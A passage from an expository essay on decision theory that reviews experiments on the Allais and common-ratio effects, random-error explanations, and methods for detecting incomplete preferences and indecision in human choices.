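Mistakes are harder to spot without asking people. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that several experimenters found far fewer violations when they presented the Allais options as compound lotteries. We would expect this if people overlook the prizes that both options share, but an easier display may also just reduce random slips. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying choices that people could improve: documenting specific misconceptions, asking how confident people are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where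 it is objectively wrong. The three methods flagged different choices and had conflicting implications for which risk preferences are legitimate.

### Random error

The last explanation keeps expected utility and adds noise. In the simplest model, a fresh random error is added to each option's expected utility whenever the agent chooses. With errors of the standard logistic form, the probability that she picks the safe option is

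1/(1 + e^(−s × gap)),

where the gap is the safe option's expected utility minus the risky one's, and s measures how sensitive she is to it.

In the common-ratio problem, if u($3,000) is 0.85 on a scale where u($0) is 0 and u($4,000) is 1, the sure $3,000 has an expected utility 0.05 higher than the 80% chance of $4,000. With a sensitivity of 40, she picks the sure $3,000 88% of the time. Dividing both chances by four doesn't change her preference, but it shrinks the gap to 0.0125, and she now picks the safer option only 62% of the time. In a population of people exactly like her, with independent errors, 33% would choose the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, while only 7% would make the opposite pair of choices. An experimenter would see a common-ratio effect even though nobody's underlying preferences violate expected utility.

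This kind of noise doesn't explain the original Allais problem. The difference in expected utility between the two options is 0.11v − 0.10 in both pairs, so the noise makes A exactly as likely as C, and "A and D" exactly as common as "B and C". In the experiment with 236 people, 44% chose A and D, while 7% chose B and C. Noise can produce that result only if people make bigger errors in one pair than in the other.

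The prediction also depends on where the noise enters. In 2006, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed letting the utility function itself fluctuate instead of adding an error to each option. Whatever utilities the agent has at the moment of choice, dividing both probabilities by four can't change which option she prefers, so she picks the safe option equally often in both problems. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think this is the better way to make expected utility random. With a separate error on each option, the agent's momentary preferences almost always violate independence, and she can even choose a stochastically dominated option.

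If everyone has the same underlying preference for the safer option, and errors are equally likely to favour either option, neither kind of noise can make a majority choose the riskier one, however small the gap in expected utility becomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, 80% took the sure amount in the first problem, but 65% took the riskier option in the second. A uniform population of expected utility maximisers with such errors therefore can't explain the result.

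Echenique and Tserenjigmid use this switch of majorities as their test. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann found the standard effect in 59% of 143 experimental designs, no effect in 30% and the reverse in about 10%. Under Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test, 41% of the same designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

Real populations are mixed, however, and in a mixed population the share choosing the safe option can cross 50% from one problem to the other. In an example from the appendix to a 2022 working paper by Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues, two-thirds of people truly prefer the safe option in both problems and one-third truly prefer the risky one. The first group never errs in the first problem but chooses at random in the second, while the other group never errs in either. As a result, 67% of people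 choose the safe option in the first problem and 33% in the second.

If everybody is at least as error-prone in the second problem as in the first, noise cannot reduce the safe option's share in the second to less than half its share in the first. Kahneman and Tversky's 80% should then have fallen no lower than 40%, but it fell to 35%. If some people are more error-prone in the first problem and others in the second, noise can reduce the share to as little as 30%. Under this looser assumption, noise can explain most published results, so the test loses most of its power to detect anything else.

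### Valuations instead of choices

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking people for amounts. The first question asked what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $30. The second asked what prize would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two answers are the same, because the second question divides both probabilities by five and this common factor cancels. Someone with a real common-ratio preference gives a higher answer to the second question.

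Extra noise moves a choice percentage towards 50%, which looks like a change of preference. In a valuation, noise spreads the answers out, but if the errors are symmetric, it doesn't make the second answer more likely to be the higher one. If the errors are added to the dollar amount and average zero, the mean answers stay equal too.

McGranaghan and colleagues ran an experiment with 900 online participants. Each participant faced one common ratio (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) and five probabilities of winning, from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes fifteen comparisons across the sample. Significantly more people leaned towards the common-ratio preference than the other way in only one comparison. Significantly more leaned the other way in six, and the other eight showed no clear difference. The researchers concluded that there is no systematic common-ratio preference.

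These results also count against rank-dependent utility. When the researchers fitted prospect theory to participants' answers to the first type of question, it predicted that answers to the second would be $3.15 to $8.63 higher. The actual averages ranged from $2.05 lower to $1.00 higher.

But the only comparison that favoured the classic effect was the closest to the classic problem, with an 80% chance and a ratio of 0.2. In that comparison, 140 people leaned towards the effect and 104 against it. When the researchers instead fixed the safe amount and asked how large the risky prize would have to be, the split at the same probabilities was 174 to 79. "No systematic preference" is a fair summary of the whole range, but less so of the probabilities that most earlier experimenters had tested.

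The same participants also made ordinary choices, and these don't always match their valuations. In the three groups that chose between $22 and a 90% chance of $30, and then between scaled-down versions, 32% to 37% made the common-ratio choices and 9% to 16% made the reverse ones. Their average valuations leaned slightly the other way. Since those valuations were close to $22, simple noise should have made the two patterns roughly equally common. The mismatch may be a fluke, since it comes from only three of sixty groups, with 65 to 74 people in each, but it suggests that people answer the two kinds of question differently.

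Comparing valuations also requires assumptions about errors. Suppose utility is the square root of money and the correct answer is $16, which has a utility of 4. An error of one unit of utility in either direction gives $9 or $25, which average $17. An error of two units gives $4 or $36, which average $20. The noisier answer is therefore higher on average, even though the preference is the same. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if risk aversion and the size of the errors can vary enough, the two averages can take any positive values. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged this bias. But in the standard additive model with a risk-averse agent, it inflates the second answer and so favours finding the effect, which makes it a poor explanation for why they didn't find one. Comparing how many people lean each way avoids this problem, but assumes that the errors in the two answers are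 jointly symmetric.

In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich answer each of 18 questions eleven times, at their own pace, and recorded how long each answer took. People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and the researchers used this to separate preference from noise. If, for every time limit, a student chose one option at least as often as the other in the answers she gave within that limit, and more often for at least one limit, then every model in a broad class that fits her data gives that option the higher utility, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

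The method identified a preference in 89% of cases. Among students with an identified preference in both halves of a common-ratio problem, 52% to 65% preferred the risky option in the scaled-down half, but only 9% to 14% did so when the alternative was certain. Two of the three Allais-type problems also showed the effect, more weakly. Noise alone can't explain this. However, the method assumes that every pair of options has an underlying ranking. It could therefore classify an undecided student as preferring the sure money if she took it quickly and regularly, as Levi's secondary criterion requires.

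In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, the most extensive follow-up, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) gathered valuations and choices from 2,102 people over twenty combinations of probability and ratio. Both Allais effects appeared near the classic numbers. Elsewhere, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect often reversed. They estimate that about half the variation in valuations reflects differences in preference and the rest is noise. So noise matters a lot, but some of the violations look like real preferences. The leading rank-dependent models don't describe those preferences well, since they imply that both effects should appear almost everywhere.

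### The small-improvement test

None of these studies was designed to detect indecision. The classic test, due to Savage, adds a small bonus, say a dollar, to one option. This settles the choice if the person is indifferent, but may not if she hasn't ranked the options. Suppose someone hasn't ranked $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000. On a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $4,000 has utility 1, her permissible values for u($3,000) run from 0.75 to 0.85, and utility rises evenly between $3,000 and $4,000. At 0.75, the sure amount must rise to $3,200 to match the gamble, so any bonus under $200 leaves her undecided.

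With forced choices, the test requires more than one choice, because someone who takes the gamble over $3,001 may simply prefer the gamble. To rule that out, the experimenter also has to offer her a slightly better gamble and see her choose $3,000 instead. No one with a stable ranking can choose against the bonus both times, but someone who is undecided and picks at random with equal odds will do so a quarter of the time.

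Someone who is indifferent and makes random errors will also sometimes choose against the bonus both times. If her u($3,000) is exactly 0.8 and she has the same sensitivity of 40, an extra dollar raises her chance of taking the sure money from 50% to 50.2%, so she will do this in about a quarter of cases. People may also ignore a dollar when thousands are at stake.

Larger bonuses can separate the two explanations. The error-prone chooser takes the sure money more often as it grows, about 69% of the time at $3,100 and 83% at $3,200. The coin-tosser takes it 50% of the time until it reaches $3,200, and then takes it every time. Seeing this difference requires many repetitions with the same person, because pooling people whose ranges differ would turn their separate jumps into a gradual rise, and the two explanations would look alike again. An undecided person who always takes the sure money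 for security is no easier to identify, because she looks as if she prefers it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Asking people the same question repeatedly is not enough to tell the explanations apart. In the Zurich experiment, students gave the same answer all eleven times in only 42% of cases, and every student changed an answer at least once. This is evidence against perfectly stable choice, but the changes may come from error, indecision or a liking for variety. Adeney, an economist at Caltech, tested these explanations on people who appeared to prefer mixtures of options to the options themselves. Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixtures, while about 75% fitted random choice.

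Offering people the chance to defer is a more promising test. Someone who knows what she wants has no reason to pay even a little to postpone the choice, but an undecided person might if she hopes to make up her mind. Reports of being unsure also help, but someone can feel unsure even when she slightly prefers one option, so the experimenter needs to know how wide a range of amounts she is unsure about.

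In each row of the table, predictions with the same symbol are identical or hard to tell apart in practice. "Stable preferences" means complete preferences that violate independence.

| Observation | Incomplete preferences | Stable preferences | Mistake | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | May switch, unless she follows a fixed secondary criterion † | Same answer * | Same answer until she notices the error * | Switches at times, mostly in close calls † |
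| A small bonus on one option | Need not decide the choice † | Decides it if she was indifferent * | Decides it if she was indifferent * | Makes the improved option slightly more likely † |
| An offer to defer at a small cost | May accept | Declines * | Declines * | Declines, except perhaps in close calls * |
| Reflection on the conflict | May keep both answers and still accept independence * | Keeps both answers and rejects independence * | Corrects an answer because of independence † | Corrects an answer that was a slip † |
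| A question about being unsure | Unsure over a range of amounts † | Sure, unless nearly indifferent * | Sure, unless nearly indifferent * | Unsure in close calls † |

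## Letting people report that they cannot decide

The most direct way to detect indecision is to stop forcing people to choose. Since the 1980s, experimenters have let subjects answer "I don't know", put off a choice or leave it to chance. Payment is a problem for all of these methods.

In a standard experiment, the experimenter picks one question at random at the end and gives the subject the option she chose, so she does best by always choosing the option she prefers. This rule doesn't specify what she gets if she answered "I don't know", and whatever she gets will affect how often she gives that answer. If she gets nothing, she will pick an option even when she is undecided. If she gets a bonus, she will say "I don't know" even when she has a preference. If a coin toss picks the option for her, people who simply like leaving things to chance will also say "I don't know".

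Letting subjects leave a choice to a coin toss barely discourages laziness. Suppose a subject values one option at $9.50 and the other at $9. The coin toss costs her 25 cents on average, but if the experimenter pays out on only one of 50 questions, picked at random, the expected cost is half a cent. She might gladly give up half a cent to avoid thinking about the question.

No simple payment gives subjects an incentive to report honestly that they cannot decide. Payments reward honesty by giving the subject something she prefers to what she would otherwise have got, and if she hasn't ranked two options, giving her one instead of the other cannot serve as that reward.

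### Asking outright

One common format is a table of choices. The left-hand option is the same in every row, say an even chance of $20 or nothing, and the right-hand option is a sure amount that rises from row to row. In each row, the subject marks the lottery, the sure amount or "not sure". If she marks the lottery up to $6, "not sure" from $7 to $10 and the sure amount from $11 up, then $7 to $10 is her imprecision interval, the range over which she reports being unsure which option is better.

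Cohen, Jaffray and Said ran experiments of this kind in 1985 and 1987, the earliest that the economists Nielsen and Rigotti know of (*Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, 2022). About 10% of the subjects displayed indecision. According to Agranov and Ortoleva (*Ranges of Randomization*, 2023), a subject who answered "I do not know" over an interval was paid as if she had switched from one option to the other at its midpoint. A subject who knew exactly where she would switch could therefore report a wide interval centered on that point and be paid the same.

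In a 2015 study by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, subjects could mark rows as "not sure" but also had to name a single switching point, and only that point affected their pay. This gave them an incentive to report the switching point truthfully, but no incentive to use the "not sure" marks accurately, and 87% of subjects used them. Some may have marked a few rows around their switching point because it seemed careful.

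Strength-of-preference scales, which Butler and Loomes used, have the same weakness. The subject chooses an option and also says whether she definitely or only probably prefers it. In a table of choices between a lottery and different amounts of money, her imprecision interval runs from where she stops definitely preferring the lottery to where she starts definitely preferring the money. This format is easy to add to an ordinary experiment because she still makes a paid choice every time. But "probably" might mean that she is unsure which option is better, or that she is sure one is better but only slightly. People may also differ in how confident they must be before they say "definitely".

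Arlo-Costa and colleagues instead gave subjects a third button to press when they neither preferred one option nor had concluded that the two were equally good. This response comes closest to what the theory means by an unranked pair, but subjects must grasp a distinction that most people never draw in daily life. Indifferent subjects also need their own button, or some of them will press the third one.

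### Putting off the choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, looked for behaviour that reveals indecision. Their subjects could choose between lotteries and sure amounts, or pay a small cost to postpone the choice to a later session. Subjects who were indifferent or already knew what they preferred had no reason to pay. Many postponed anyway, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

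This method is less likely than a free "I don't know" to mistake indifference or laziness for indecision, since postponing costs money and means facing the question again. But Cettolin and Riedl (2015) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that it assumes a link between being undecided and wanting to keep one's options open. Someone with complete preferences might pay to wait because she expects her circumstances to change. An undecided person who expects to be just as undecided next week has no reason to pay, so the method can also miss indecision.

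A shorter delay removes some of these explanations. In an experiment by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 35% of subjects paid a little to choose a headset at the end of the session instead of immediately. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that lets subjects defer their decision in rows of a choice list. The deferred rows give a range for the subject's utility instead of a single value. An analyst could compare this range with a set of permissible utility functions.

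### Leaving it to chance

Agranov and Ortoleva changed the table of choices in another way. In each row, the subject enters a number from 0 to 10. Zero gives her the left-hand option, 10 gives her the right-hand one, and 3 gives her a 30% chance of the right-hand option and a 70% chance of the left-hand one. Her pay therefore depends on the range she reports, which is the set of rows where she enters a number other than 0 or 10.

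An expected utility maximiser has no reason to mix two options unless she is indifferent between them, because the expected utility of a mixture lies between those of the two options. Since the right-hand option improves from row to row, she can be indifferent in at most one row. Yet about three-quarters of subjects mixed over a range of rows in at least two of the three main questions. When choosing between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, they mixed on average for every sure amount from $5.30 to $11.90.

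The top of that range is surprising, since the lottery is worth only $10 on average. Compared with taking $11.90 for certain, giving each option a 50% chance costs the subject 95 cents on average and adds risk. The range extended above $10 for 73% of subjects, so these people were not simply avoiding risk.

People may have mixed because they couldn't decide, but complete preferences can also produce such a range. Agranov and Ortoleva give the example of someone with rank-dependent preferences who values money at face value but treats probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75% as if they were 30%, 33⅓% and 50%. An even chance of $9 or nothing is worth $3 to her. If she tosses a coin between that lottery and a sure $3, she has a 25% chance of $9 and a 50% chance of $3, which is worth

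0.30 × $9 + (0.50 − 0.30) × $3 = $3.30.

She strictly prefers the coin toss to either option. By the same calculation, she would toss the coin for any sure amount between $1.50 and about $3.37, so an experimenter would see a range even though she has ranked everything.

Cautious expected utility can't explain these ranges. If the cautious agent values a lottery at less than $8, at least one of her utility functions makes the lottery worth less than $8. Under that function, any mixture of the lottery with $8 is also worth less than $8, so she takes the $8 rather than mix. If she values the lottery at $8 or more, mixing in $8 can't raise its value, so she again has no reason to mix.

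Fear of regret could also lead people to leave a choice to chance, since they would feel less responsible for a bad outcome. Agranov and Ortoleva report that when Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker asked about this in a questionnaire, regret explained the behaviour of only a small group, and most answers pointed to incomplete preferences. Some mixing may not be deliberate, since Adeney attributed most apparent preferences for mixtures to random choice.

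Experimenters can also look for subjects who create their own mixtures by varying their answers to a repeated question. In a 2017 experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked the same question several times and told subjects they were doing so. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 70% of subjects varied their answers. Because subjects were told about the repetition, failure to notice it can't explain the changes, but other explanations remain possible.

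### Paying on estimated preferences

Nielsen and Rigotti don't pay subjects directly for any answer, so they avoid paying for "I don't know". Their subjects compare two gambles at a time and choose one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they rank equally, or "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". The experimenters estimate each subject's preferences from her answers, ignoring any question she answered with "I don't know", and give her the gamble they predict she would choose in a question she never saw.

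An undecided subject who guesses risks distorting the estimate, while a subject who hides a real preference makes it less precise. If she wants a gamble that suits her, she should report what she knows and admit what she doesn't. Nielsen and Rigotti tried two versions of the rule:

- In one, they fitted a utility function with a single adjustable number for risk aversion, and used it to predict her choice between two fixed gambles. But this assumes that her utility function has the right shape, and that she has a preference between those two gambles.
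- In the other, they started with ten random gambles. Whenever she preferred a gamble to the one they were comparing it with, they replaced one of the ten with an improved version of the gamble she preferred, which paid more in every case. At the end, she had an equal chance of getting one of the ten or the comparison gamble. This makes no assumption about utility, but someone who believed that the original ten were excellent would do better to hide her preferences.

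Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that neither version makes honest reporting optimal for every possible subject. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that a subject who strictly prefers a mixture of two gambles cannot report that preference. In practice, the choice of version hardly mattered, as subjects answered "I don't know" in 2.6% of comparisons under one and 2.7% under the other. When the experimenters showed everyone a technical explanation of the estimation, the share of people who ever used the answer fell from 41% to 31%, which suggests that the explanation discouraged some people from using it.

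The gambles depended on whether a dictionary website's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One comparison gamble paid $11 if it was and $9 if it wasn't, and the other paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Each of the 639 online participants compared both with 25 other gambles. They also answered the same questions again as forced choices, with only the first two answers available and ordinary payment for their choices.

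Nielsen and Rigotti found that 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know. Those participants said so in only 3.3 of 50 questions on average, and the highest count for any participant was 17.

Several checks suggest that people meant what they said. When the two gambles were identical, 93% called them equal and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and indecision between very different ones, such as a fairly safe gamble and a lopsided one. A separate group of 200 compared two gambles that each paid $14 in one case and an unknown amount in the other. When the unknown amounts differed between the gambles, 36% said they didn't know, compared with 3% when the amounts were the same.

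### Indirect signs of indecision

When participants had stated a strict preference for one gamble, they chose the other 14% of the time when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal indecision that people don't notice in themselves. If each reversal counts as indecision, 98% of participants have incomplete preferences.

We can learn very little from that figure, because each participant had 48 chances to reverse herself, even leaving out the identical pairs. Someone with complete preferences and a 5% chance of a reversal in each comparison would have a 91% chance of at least one reversal. At the observed rate of 14%, she would be almost certain to have one.

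Where the reversals occurred is better evidence. In the comparisons where more people said they didn't know, more of the others reversed their choices, with correlations of about 0.8 for both comparison gambles. We would expect this if some pairs are hard to rank and only some people admit it. But close calls could produce the same pattern, because people make more ordinary errors in them and may also say "I don't know." Nielsen and Rigotti concede that they can't distinguish unnoticed indecision from random choice with their data.

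Forced choice also made people less consistent. About 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences that people stated when they had all four answers. Counting violations that involve reported indifference raises the second figure to 3.3%. Some of the difference is automatic, since letting people skip hard questions removes the ones they are most likely to get wrong. Indecision contributes to the inconsistency, but most of it has other causes. Only 29% of the violations under forced choice involved a comparison that the same person had called equal or undecided, compared with 22% of the consistent answers.

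### Unclear beliefs and unclear tastes

A person might be undecided because she doesn't know how likely the outcomes are or because she doesn't know how much she values them. Any indecision in the Allais problem must come from her tastes, while in Ellsberg's it must come from her beliefs.

Cettolin and Riedl studied beliefs with a table of 21 rows. In each row, the subject chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls and won €15 if she drew her colour. The first urn's mixture was known and changed by five balls from row to row, from all red to all black. The second urn's mixture was unknown and stayed the same in every row. The subject could also choose a middle option, "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random draw decided between them.

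Someone who gives the unknown urn a single probability of winning should choose the middle option at most once, in the row where the known urn offers the same probability. Someone who regards every probability from 33% to 47% as permissible can't rank the urns in the rows where the known urn offers 35%, 40% or 45%, and might choose the middle option in all three. Of the 35 subjects in the main analysis, 48% chose it more than once, usually in consecutive rows. Cettolin and Riedl had dropped 20 of the original 55 subjects for choosing an obviously worse option in the first or last row.

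In another group, they replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50. Only 10% of these subjects chose the middle option more than once, so carelessness or a general tendency to choose the middle column can't explain the first result. When they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20, subjects used the middle option in rows where the known urn had a higher chance of winning, as the theory predicts.

A liking for randomness could still explain the pattern, since tossing a coin between a known and an unknown urn reduces the uncertainty. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this in a second experiment by measuring how much people would pay to randomise. Halevy and colleagues explain that the test assumes people with complete preferences who choose to randomise must value doing so, while undecided people need not. About half of the people who had shown the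 pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. Only half of all participants had shown the pattern, so perhaps a quarter of all participants clearly fit incomplete preferences.

Halevy and colleagues designed a test whose results are harder to explain away. They show a subject two shapes and let her bet on which is larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. She compares each bet with a lottery that pays the same prize with a known chance, and gives a lower and an upper bound for that chance. A computer then draws a chance at random. If it is above her upper bound, she gets the lottery, and if it is below her lower bound, she gets the bet. If it is in between, a coin toss decides. She also chooses directly between the two bets, and can mix them in any proportion.

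Suppose she answers "45% to 55%" for both bets. Faced with a 54% lottery, she is then choosing a coin toss between the lottery and a bet on the left-hand shape over the lottery itself, and likewise for the right-hand shape. If her preferences are complete, she must like each coin toss at least as much as the lottery. If she also likes mixing, she must like an even mixture of the two coin tosses at least as much. But half of that mixture is the 54% lottery and the other half is a random bet on left or right, which wins exactly half the time. Her total chance is

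0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 50% = 52%,

and nobody prefers a 52% chance of a prize to a 54% chance of the same prize. A liking for mixing therefore can't explain her answers, and indecision can.

The 218 students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those rounds, their answers ruled out complete preferences of this very general kind. They mixed the two bets directly in 63% of all rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of this mixing, and complete preferences that favor mixtures could explain another 38%. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30% to incompleteness, though some of it may be mistakes. This share falls to 26% when they exclude the three easiest rounds and the subjects who failed any of them.

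They also compared two pairs of shapes, one of two squares and the other of two rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger shape in both pairs. With the squares, half of them gave each bet a precise 50% chance and 32% gave a range. With the rectangles, 18% gave a precise 50% chance and 54% gave a range. People have to weigh length against width to compare two rectangles, and this seems to make them undecided rather than indifferent.

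These two experiments show that unclear beliefs can leave people undecided, but not that unclear beliefs are the usual cause. Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants how likely the word was to be a verb and whether they were certain of their answer. Of those who were uncertain, 43% reported incomplete preferences, but so did 36% of those who were certain. When the experimenters gave new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still said at least once that they didn't know, almost the same share as before, so most of this indecision must come from tastes.

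This seems to conflict with the result for the sure €7.50, where the odds were also known but hardly anyone chose the middle option repeatedly. The wording may be part of the reason, because Cettolin and Riedl labelled their option "indifferent", and an undecided person could reasonably think that this didn't describe her. Agranov and Ortoleva asked people for a number instead and let them mix the two options in steps of one tenth. They found wide ranges in nearly the same kind of choice, and suggest that Cettolin and Riedl's loaded wording or their restriction to even odds may explain the difference. The questions also differed in difficulty, because Nielsen and Rigotti deliberately chose gambles that were hard to rank.

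Only the results with known odds bear on the Allais and common-ratio problems. They make it plausible that some people are undecided about such lotteries, but the estimated share depends on what the experimenter counts as indecision. It is about a tenth if the experimenter counts repeated use of an "indifferent" option, two-fifths for a single "I don't know", and three-quarters for a range of mixtures.

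### Choosing a method

| Aim | Suitable method | What can pass for incompleteness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how wide the indecision is | A table with a "not sure" column and a paid switching point | Vagueness, which costs nothing |
| Separate indecision from indifference | Four answers, with payment on estimated preferences | Laziness, or distrust of the payment rule |
| See whether people act on their indecision | A small fee for postponing | Waiting for news, or wanting to stay flexible |
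| See how people settle a hard choice | A scale for mixing the two options | A liking for randomness, or fear of regret |
| Test for unclear beliefs | Ranges for two opposite bets, as in Halevy and colleagues | Mistakes in using the ranges |

Karni and Vierø (2022) proposed payment schemes that would measure unclear beliefs and unclear tastes separately. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) knew of no experiment that had validated such schemes, so for now, experimenters will have to combine imperfect methods and check for each rival explanation.

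To tell indifference from indecision, the experimenter can give indifference its own button and include some pairs of identical options. People who understand the buttons will call those pairs equal. Adding Savage's small bonus to one option also helps, especially if the experimenter tries bonuses of several sizes.

To catch lazy answers, experimenters should include some questions where one option pays more whatever happens. Someone who says "I don't know" to those is answering carelessly. The order of the buttons should vary, and "I don't know" should take as much effort as any other answer. Response times can also help, since lazy answers ought to be fast. In the experiment with the shapes, subjects whose answers ruled out the general kind of complete preferences took a median of 39.6 seconds to settle on them, compared with 34.6 seconds for the others. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants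 also took longest over "I don't know", though the difference was too small to be conclusive.

A liking for randomness is harder to rule out, because it can lead to the same choices as indecision. The experimenter can charge a small fee for the coin toss, on the assumption that people who enjoy it will pay and people who cannot decide will pick an option instead. It is safer to leave chance out of the "I don't know" answer, as Nielsen and Rigotti did.

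For the Allais problem, the best of these methods is probably the four-answer format with stated odds, together with a forced version of the same questions for the same people. The experimenter could then check whether the people who choose A and D when forced are the ones who say they can't rank the options when that answer is allowed.

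## Whether indecision accounts for the violations

Many people are undecided about some lotteries and many violate expected utility, but the indecision may not explain the violations. Someone can be unsure whether a lottery is worth £9 or £11 to her and still choose A and D because she has a settled preference for certainty. To show that indecision is responsible, researchers need a theory of how undecided people choose and evidence that they choose that way.

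### Levi's theory as a description of people

Levi meant his theory as an account of ideal rationality, so ordinary people's failure to live up to it wouldn't refute him. But he also used it to explain the usual choices in the Allais and Ellsberg problems, and that explanation works only if the people making them are undecided. The philosopher Patrick Maher challenged Levi's treatment of the two problems in *Levi on the Allais and Ellsberg Paradoxes* (1989), and Levi answered in *Reply to Maher* (1989). Maher and the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima then tested the theory experimentally in *On The Descriptive Adequacy of Levi's Decision Theory* (1991), and Levi responded in *Reply to Maher and Kashima* (1991).

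The exchange didn't change Maher's mind. In *Independence* (1993), a chapter of his book *Betting on Theories*, he still regarded choices like those in the Allais problem as fairly strong prima facie evidence that many people reject the independence axiom. He added that many people don't find the axiom compelling when they consider it directly. This second kind of evidence is hard for Levi to explain, because his undecided agent accepts independence and never violates it. Maher himself defends the axiom in the same chapter.

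Levi's theory is hard to test because it requires people to choose an E-admissible option but leaves the secondary criterion open-ended.

Suppose someone chooses from ten pairs of lotteries and can't rank the lotteries in any pair. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the first part of the theory allows all of them. If we add a fixed criterion that always picks a winner, the theory allows only one. But if we can pick a new criterion for each pair after seeing the answers, the theory allows all 1,024 again. It would then rule out very few kinds of choice. One is choosing an option that isn't best under any permissible utility function, and few experiments on the Allais problem offer such an option.

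Maher and Kashima cite two of Maher's papers in the philosophy of science on why a theory gains more support from a result it predicted than from one it was made to fit. Levi's explanation of the Allais choices was made to fit them. To gain more support, it needs a criterion that someone has fixed in advance and then tested on a different problem.

Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, test the first part of such theories without assuming a particular secondary criterion. Their toolkit checks whether a set of choices could come from someone maximising an incomplete preference, even if the analyst has seen only some of the options that person would be willing to choose. They use it to compare complete and incomplete preferences on data from three existing experiments. They also warn that tests of this kind can become computationally hard or even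 require infinite data.

### Preference reversals

Preference reversals gave Levi's criterion a trial on a different problem. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. A typical pair looks like this:

- The likely win: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, otherwise lose $1.
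- The long shot: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the one they are more likely to win but would demand more money to sell the other. If prices reflect preferences, these people prefer each bet to the other.

Indecision could explain this. Suppose someone thinks the likely win could be worth anything from $3.50 to $3.90 to her, and the long shot anything from $2 to $6. She can't rank them, so she decides by security and chooses the likely win, which has the smaller possible loss. If asked for selling prices, she might play safe and name the most each bet could be worth to her, which is $3.90 for the likely win and $6 for the long shot. She would then have put a higher price on the bet she turned down, even though she never preferred either one.

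Levi gave an account of this kind, which the philosopher Erik Angner examined in *Levi's Account of Preference Reversals* (2002). If people choose by security, then in nearly all reversals they should choose the bet with the smaller loss. Angner concluded that the available evidence appears to disconfirm Levi's account.

The prediction can fail because the bet with the likelier win sometimes has the larger loss. In another pair from the early experiments, one bet gave 29 chances in 36 of winning $2 and otherwise a loss of $1. The other gave 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and otherwise a loss of 50 cents. The long shot has the smaller possible loss, so a preference for security can't explain why anyone would choose the likelier win.

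A different criterion could explain the reversals but not the Allais choices that Levi set out to explain. Undecided people might choose whichever option has the better chance of winning, which in the reversals is always the likely win. In the Allais problem, they would then choose A over B, because 100% is better than 99%, but also C over D, because 11% is better than 10%, whereas the usual choice is D. In the common-ratio problem, they would choose a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000, which is also the opposite of the usual choice.

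People might use different criteria for different problems, but then someone needs to say in advance which criterion applies to which problem. Even if Angner is right, people who reverse their preferences may be undecided, but they don't seem to choose by comparing worst cases.

### How a range of answers can pull an unsure person

The economists David Butler and Graham Loomes also attributed these reversals to indecision, but without a secondary criterion. In their model, which they took from an unpublished 1986 paper by MacCrimmon and Smith, an unsure person first rules out the answers that are obviously wrong. She then picks an answer from the remaining range, and the limits of that range influence her choice.

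Applied to the first pair of bets above, the model predicts the usual reversal. A sensible price for the likely win can't exceed $4, and $3.85 is already near that limit, so an unsure person has far more room to price it too low than too high. A sensible price for the long shot could be anything up to $16, so she has more room to price it too high. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, also had people value bets by naming an equally good chance of winning instead of an amount of money. This changes the limits on sensible values, and the model then predicts the opposite reversal, in which people choose the long shot but value the likely win more highly. They found both reversals, and the second had apparently never been reported before.

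Butler and Loomes (2011), in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, then applied the model to violations of expected utility. Suppose a subject has a lottery that gives an 80% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing, and she has to find an equally good lottery along a path of alternatives. The path starts with an 80% chance of $40 and otherwise $20, which is obviously better than her lottery. The chance of $40 falls two percentage points at a time until she gets $20 for certain. Then the chance of $20 falls until it reaches 80%, with nothing otherwise, which is obviously worse than her lottery. Her answer has to lie somewhere between these two ends, which are 100 percentage points apart along the path.

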